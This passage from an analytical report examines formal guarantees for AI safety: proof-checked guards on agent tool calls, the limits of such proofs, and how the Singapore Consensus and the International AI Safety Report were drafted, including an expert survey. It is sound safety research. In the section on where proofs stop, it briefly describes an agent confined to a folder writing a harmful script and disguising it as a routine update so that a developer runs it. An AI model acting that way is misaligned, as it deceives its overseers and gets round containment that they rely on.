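Researchers have also begun to apply these methods to scaffolding. *LEANGUARD* (2026) places a checker between an agent and its tools, with a Lean policy that defines which calls the agent may make. On a set of customer-service tasks, unguarded agents made at least 33 forbidden calls. Guarded agents made none, as expected, because the same policy defined and blocked forbidden calls. The agents' success at their tasks didn't change significantly when the guard gave them feedback, which is a more informative result. The guard can also look for a similar call that is allowed and return it with a proof that the call complies with the policy.

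In *Sapien* (2026), a language model writes the policy before each task, using the user's request and the tool descriptions. Separate software checks every call the agent makes and notifies the agent of any refusal. This saves a great deal of work compared with writing policies by hand, and because the policy is written before the agent reads any outside material, it is harder for an attacker to influence the rules. But if the model misunderstands the request, the software will enforce the wrong policy. A proof about the enforcement software wouldn't help, because the mistake is in the policy itself.

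### Is the maturity judgement out of date?

The 2026 edition of the Consensus claims that quantitative and formal methods are not "common or practical" for frontier AI systems, and that these methods can't give strong assurance about how such systems behave. The new results don't affect the second claim, because a proof about a file tool doesn't cover the advice a model gives.

The first claim has held up less well, because writing the proof is no longer the main obstacle for a short program with a good specification. The claim was still defensible in July 2026, since the best published VeriContest score for proofs was 14 per cent and the Lean results came three months later. But Bengio and colleagues gave the whole topic one rating, so readers can't tell that proofs about software were much closer to practical use than proofs about the model.

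Specifications are now the bigger problem. VeriContest sets code, specifications and proofs as separate tasks. From a description in ordinary language, GPT-5.5 wrote correct code for 92.2 per cent of the problems and an acceptable specification for 48.3 per cent. When it received both the specification and the code, it wrote a proof for 13.95 per cent. If success at each step were independent, a model that had to do all three from the description would succeed on about 6 per cent of problems. The benchmark's authors set GPT-5.5 that task too, and it managed 5.3 per cent. With perfect proofs, the figure would rise only to

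0.922 × 0.483 ≈ 0.445,

or about 45 per cent. Newer models may write better specifications, but Serbanuta and colleagues say they don't yet know how well their results carry over to customers' code, for which someone has to write the specification from scratch.

Real scaffolding is also more complex than a competition problem. Ganguly and colleagues excluded programs that keep information between calls from AEGIS, as well as common features such as hash tables, because their tools couldn't handle them. An agent's scaffolding keeps a lot of information between calls and uses files, networks and several processes at once. The seL4 kernel shows that people can verify demanding software of this sort with enough effort, but nobody has yet shown how much of that effort AI-written proofs would save for a complete agent system.

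In late 2026, proofs seem practical for small, critical components, such as the check on file addresses, but still experimental for the scaffolding as a whole. They are probably not common for either, and the companion report on agents supports that view.

### What the companion report recommends

The companion report to the 2026 Consensus sets out ten principles for managing the risks of AI agents. The first, least privilege, comes closest to requiring a proof. Bengio and colleagues write that trustworthy delegation "requires the guarantee that their actions remain within appropriate scope". They recommend permission checks, limits on how often an agent may call a tool, and isolated environments, but not a proof that any of these work. They also mention an OpenAI coding agent that can edit files only in its active workspace, a restriction nearly identical to the folder property.

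The fourth principle, validated deployment, means testing an agent before release and giving it only as much freedom as the evidence supports. Developers test the agent in realistic settings and grade its behaviour using fixed rules, other AI models or human reviewers. They then release it in stages and reassess it as it operates. These steps are sensible, but they validate it through testing and review, without proving any property of the agent or its scaffolding.

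Under the seventh principle, runtime assurance, an agent must "continue to satisfy the properties that were validated". This sounds more formal, but the recommended methods are monitoring, detecting when behaviour drifts, protecting the agent's memory and isolating each session. Bengio and colleagues mention only one formal analysis, in two sentences. AgentArmor, from the Chinese company ByteDance, turns the record of an agent's actions into a graph and analyses it as if it were a program.

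The companion report describes current practice and barely mentions formal methods. This is good evidence that few developers use them on agents, but not that the methods fail. AI agents reached real outside systems during tests in 2026, which gives developers a practical reason to want stronger containment. The companion report would have been a natural place to suggest proofs about sandboxes and permission checks, since the main report mentions both uses.

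### Where the proof stops

A proof covers a mathematical description of the software and its connections to the outside world. Applying it to a running machine means assuming that each step from the description to the machine is correct. Asymptotic's proofs, for instance, are about Lean translations of Rust programs. The researchers ran translations of 105 programs on 19,555 test cases, and every output matched that of the original program. These tests are strong evidence that those translations are faithful, but they do not prove it, and the running program also depends on a compiler.

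Someone then has to configure the software. If an administrator sets the permitted folder to the top-level folder, which contains every file on the computer, the property "no tool call can write outside the named folder" is still true but no longer protects anything. A solver like the one in *ClawLess* can catch settings that break a stated rule, but not settings that break a rule someone forgot to state. Bengio and colleagues list configuration errors among the problems that current practice leaves partly unsolved. Hardware can also fail, for example if a memory fault changes an address after the check has approved it.

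People can also undo the protection. An agent confined to /work can write a harmful script there and describe it as a routine update, and a developer may then run it with full access to the computer. The folder property still holds, because the agent never wrote outside /work. Asking people to approve every risky step only partly solves this. The companion report describes *approval fatigue*, in which users who see too many requests start to accept them without looking. Proofs could help a little by making some requests unnecessary, so people can pay more attention to the rest.

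## How the texts were agreed, and what they show about expert opinion

Neither the International AI Safety Report nor the Singapore Consensus records a vote on formal guarantees. A fairly small group drafted each text, many more people commented on it, and the published versions don't show who objected to what. The texts are evidence of what a wide range of experts was willing to accept, which may be quite different from what most of them believe. Several people who lead research on guarantees also led the drafting, so it matters whether other experts agree with them.

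### How the Report was written

The January 2025 edition had 96 contributors. Bengio chaired a writing team of 31, with Sören Mindermann as scientific lead and Daniel Privitera as lead writer. The others were 32 senior advisers and a 33-member advisory panel, with one nominee each from 30 countries, the European Union, the OECD and the United Nations. Bengio and colleagues state that the independent experts who wrote the text had full discretion over its content. By contrast, governments approve the UN climate panel's main summaries line by line.

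Outsiders also reviewed the text. The acknowledgements list 19 civil society groups and 14 companies, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and the Chinese developer Zhipu, but not OpenAI.

A disclaimer states that the Report does not represent the views of its chair, Yoshua Bengio, any individual writer or adviser, or any government, but that the chair has ultimate responsibility for it. Both can be true if the Report summarizes published research, since Bengio can answer for its accuracy without anyone agreeing with every line. In that case, though, readers can't treat a sentence about guarantees as the opinion of 96 people.

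The 96 contributors write that they "continue to disagree on several questions, minor and major", including questions about how to reduce risks. That statement doesn't list the specific questions. Readers also can't tell how many contributors doubted the claim by Bengio and colleagues that even approximate safety guarantees are not yet possible.

### How the Consensus was written

An eight-member planning committee prepared a consultation draft of the 2025 edition and sent it to the more than 100 people attending the conference, who commented in writing and in person over several rounds. The finished text is dated 8 May, 12 days after the conference.

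Song and colleagues wanted to bring together "points of broad consensus", but they also tried to include topics that researchers in universities, companies and civil society suggested. These aims can conflict, because a topic that a few people care about may not be a point of consensus. Adding 200 words on such a topic is easier than telling a colleague that her field doesn't belong, so a topic could probably get in if some participants wanted it and the rest didn't mind.

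The 2026 process was much the same, with a steering committee of 14 and again more than 100 participants. Bengio and colleagues report "a high level of expert agreement on research priorities" but give no figures. They also don't explain how many experts chose the priorities in the note for policymakers, or how they chose them. In *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) point out that neither the January 2025 Report nor the first edition of the Consensus ranks research directions.

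Some descriptions of the Consensus go further than the text. Staff of the Singapore government agency that helped to organise it wrote in *Strengthening global AI Safety* that it reflects the "shared priorities" of over 100 experts. But the contributors, who included government officials and campaigners as well as scientists, took part as individuals, and taking part did not necessarily mean endorsing every item. The Decoder, a technology news site, described guaranteed safety as the long-term goal, but the Consensus lists it as one of six design topics, without placing it above the others.

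### The people the texts have in common

Five of the 17 people who wrote the 2024 position paper on guaranteed safe AI had a listed role in at least one of these three texts.

| Author of the 2024 paper | Report, January 2025 | Consensus, May 2025 | Consensus, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yoshua Bengio | Chair | Planning committee | Steering committee |
| Stuart Russell | Senior adviser | Planning committee | Steering committee |
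| Max Tegmark | None | Planning committee and writing coordinator | Steering committee |
| David Dalrymple | Senior adviser | Contributor | None |
| Tan Zhi-Xuan | None | None | Contributor |
| The other 12 | None | None | None |

Advocates of guarantees were a small minority of the participants in Singapore, but they held three of the eight seats on the committee that prepared the first draft. That gave them much more influence over the draft than over the comments. Their share of the leadership fell to three of 14 in 2026. Bengio was the only one of the 17 on the Report's writing team.

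The two documents also have contributors in common. Bengio, Russell, Dawn Song and Ya-Qin Zhang, who made up half of the 2025 planning committee, had worked on the January 2025 Report. Mindermann and Stephen Casper helped to write all three texts in the table, and the Consensus draws on the Report by design. When the two documents agree about guarantees, the Consensus therefore adds much less evidence than a document from a separate group of experts would.

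### Did advocates secure the topic's place?

Given who held the committee seats, guarantees may have received attention because people who believed in the idea wrote it into the draft. The citations fit this explanation, since both subsections on guarantees in the first edition rely mainly on the position paper by Dalrymple and colleagues. The topic would not have needed enthusiasm from outsiders, because it was already in the draft when the comments began.

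But some people in Singapore would probably have raised formal methods anyway. Luke Ong of Nanyang Technological University, who served on both committees, has spent much of his career on the mathematics of program verification and did not co-write the 2024 paper. Djordje Žikelić contributed to both editions, and O'Brien and colleagues cite a paper he co-wrote as an example of formal verification of AI. Yong Kiam Tan, who also contributed to both, works on machine-checked proofs about software. Their presence shows support from outside the group behind the paper, but they are not neutral judges, because specialists have an interest in promoting their own field.

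The position paper by Dalrymple and colleagues lists seven earlier proposals, published between 2020 and 2024, as central examples of its approach. Every proposal shares at least one author with the position paper, so the list is no evidence of outside support. But people as different as Jeannette Wing, a computer scientist at Columbia University, and Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks, had each written in favour of such methods before they signed a joint paper. Several prominent scientists seem to have come to value the idea separately before working together.

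Both explanations are probably partly right. The presence of verification specialists is enough to explain why the Consensus covers proofs about ordinary software. The influence of the paper's authors better explains why the first edition included world models with formal guarantees, and why the citations are so narrow.

The later changes count against the idea that advocates controlled the texts. Bengio, Russell and Dalrymple held the same positions for the January 2025 Report as for the interim edition, yet the January Report left out two of the interim edition's hopeful passages about provably safe AI. The Consensus also had less text on guarantees in 2026, although Bengio, Russell and Tegmark were still on the committee and the Future of Life Institute, which Tegmark co-founded, had seven people on the lists, up from four.

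Both editions of the Consensus also state that current methods can't provide strong assurance about frontier systems. Bengio, Russell and Tegmark would probably have known of any counterexample and had good reason to mention it, but the text contains none. This makes the judgement more credible than if only sceptics had written it.

It is less of a concession than it looks, though, because anyone seeking research funding has to explain that the problem is still unsolved. Dalrymple and colleagues described their own approach as "promising and underexplored". The judgement is more convincing because critics with no stake in the approach, such as Dickson and Hatfield-Dodds, also think it is far from ready for complex AI systems.

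### The other research agendas

Song and colleagues name 13 research agendas and similar documents, besides the Report, as sources for the 2025 edition. Three come from AI companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI), two from government bodies in Britain and the United States, and eight from groups of researchers. If most of these had recommended formal guarantees, that would be good evidence of support beyond the conference.

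The two subsections on guarantees clearly draw on the position paper and cite none of the 13 agendas. The topic may still appear in those agendas, since a short summary doesn't have to cite every source, but nothing in the Consensus indicates that it came from them.

Counting how many of the 13 mention guarantees would also be a poor test of opinion. Two catalogue the risks and harms of AI, and the American one gives guidance on managing misuse, so none of these three would be expected to recommend a way to prove systems safe. Bengio is the lead author of another, and his support is already on record.

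A list drawn up outside Singapore is more informative. For their survey, O'Brien and colleagues divided technical research on AI safety and security into 105 areas in 20 categories, one of which is "Theoretical foundations and provable safety in AI systems". They started from published overviews, including two of the same 13 agendas, and consulted about 15 experts. The survey opened in December 2024, four months before the first Singapore conference, so the category can't have come from that meeting. But it isn't fully independent of the same circle, because its examples of verifiable architectures are the position paper and Bengio's paper on the cautious guardrail.

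Formal methods were also on the program of a US workshop on AI security in April 2026. According to the agenda for the National Academies' *Securing AI Systems* (2026), the first session opened with remarks by Kathleen Fisher on "the convergence of AI, cyber, and formal methods". Fisher works at ARIA, as Dalrymple did when he co-wrote the position paper, but her interest doesn't derive from his, since she had led US military research on verified software long before that. The invitation suggests that security specialists take the subject seriously, at least for software, though the agenda doesn't show whether the audience was persuaded.

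### What researchers said in a survey

O'Brien and colleagues invited 515 researchers to rate these areas between December 2024 and March 2025, and 53 did so. Participants chose categories that matched their expertise, then gave each area two scores from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). For importance, they judged whether solving the area's main problems and applying the solutions would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, meaning more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in economic damage. For tractability, they judged whether an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress.

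The researchers multiplied the two average scores to rank the 76 areas with enough answers.

| Research area | Importance | Tractability | People rating it | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight and monitoring of AI agents | 4.67 | 4.22 | 9 | 4 |
| Finding hidden or unmeasured capabilities | 4.38 | 4.25 | 16 | 6 |
| Building verifiable and robust AI architectures | 3.92 | 3.33 | 12 | 45 |
| Defending against jailbreaks and prompt injections | 3.75 | 3.25 | 4 | 51 |
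| Formal verification of AI systems | 3.82 | 3.09 | 11 | 54 |

Formal methods ranked well below monitoring, which matches the emphasis of the 2026 Consensus. But defences against jailbreaks, which AI companies clearly need, ranked between the two formal areas, so a rank near the middle doesn't mean that experts consider an area useless.

The average for verifiable architectures conceals a sharp split. Of all the areas ranked, this one had the largest disagreement, with a variance of 2.63 for importance and 2.97 for tractability. Because every score is a whole number, these figures are enough to work out roughly how people answered. With *n* scores x₁ to xₙ, the variance is

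(sum of the squared scores − (sum of the scores)²/n) / (n − 1).

Twelve scores with an average of 3.92 and a variance of 2.63 must add up to 47, and their squares must add up to 213. Only two combinations fit. Either eight people gave a 5, three gave a 2 and one gave a 1, or seven gave a 5, two gave a 4, one gave a 2 and two gave a 1. In both cases most people chose the highest score, three or four disagreed, and nobody was neutral.

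For tractability, the scores must add up to 40 and their squares to 166, and only one combination fits: five 5s, one 4, two 3s, one 2 and three 1s. Half of the group expected $10 million to bring measurable progress, and a third did not. The two most common scores were the highest and the lowest, so it is misleading to read the average of 3.33 as mild approval.

With so few people, one person's score can change the ranks a lot. If one of the three people who gave verifiable architectures a 1 for tractability had given a 5, verifiable architectures would have risen from 45th place to 32nd. O'Brien and colleagues say that the results are only a rough guide.

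The sample may also favour formal methods. The researchers invited each example paper's lead author, which would include Dalrymple and Bengio, and people tend to rate their own field highly. The survey was anonymous, so nobody can tell whether either man took part. The low scores are more striking because they came from people who had chosen this category as a match for their own expertise.

The question about money probably puts formal methods at a disadvantage. ARIA set aside £18 million for a single part of its programme, so $10 million may be too little to build world models. The answers are also nearly two years old and predate the cheap machine-checked proofs of 2026, which might have raised the scores for formal verification, at least among respondents who were thinking of software. According to O'Brien and colleagues, earlier surveys asked about governance or general attitudes to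 AI safety, so there is no older ranking to compare with this one.

### What experts agree about

An expert might think that guarantees deserve research money, that they aren't ready, that they will eventually work, or that the world needs them. It is reasonable to hold one of these opinions and reject another, though people often treat them as the same. For example, a funder who doubts that guarantees will work may still support the research because success would be so valuable.

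The claim with the most agreement, among both advocates and sceptics, is that guarantees aren't ready for frontier models. This agreement doesn't extend to small pieces of software, where evidence from 2026 suggests that guarantees are ready. No one has measured the agreement, because the survey didn't ask how close a method was to practical use.

There is also fairly good evidence that many experts think guarantees merit research. Both editions of the Consensus include the topic, and at least eight of the 12 people who rated verifiable architectures considered them important. The survey doesn't show how much research experts want, because respondents weren't asked to divide a budget, but its ranking suggests that most funders who followed it would pay for monitoring and testing first.

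These sources do not show agreement that guarantees for general-purpose AI will succeed. In the Consensus, Song and colleagues wrote only that continued work "may help", and even Dalrymple and colleagues claimed only that their methods could plausibly provide guarantees. The survey question about tractability comes closest, but it was about measurable progress in two years, a much lower bar than success, and the group was divided on it.

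The claim that guarantees are necessary has the narrowest support. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that some AI systems will soon be at least as critical to safety as aircraft and nuclear plants, that they should meet standards at least as strict, and that tests alone can't show that they meet those standards. The survey's importance score doesn't measure support for this argument. Someone could give both seat belts and better brakes a 5 for significantly reducing road deaths without thinking that either was the only way to make cars safer.

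Bengio, Russell and Tegmark signed the paper that makes the argument, and all three helped to lead both editions of the Consensus. Yet both editions describe guarantees as a possible foundation for safe systems, not a requirement. Either the three didn't propose calling them a requirement, or they couldn't get the others to agree.
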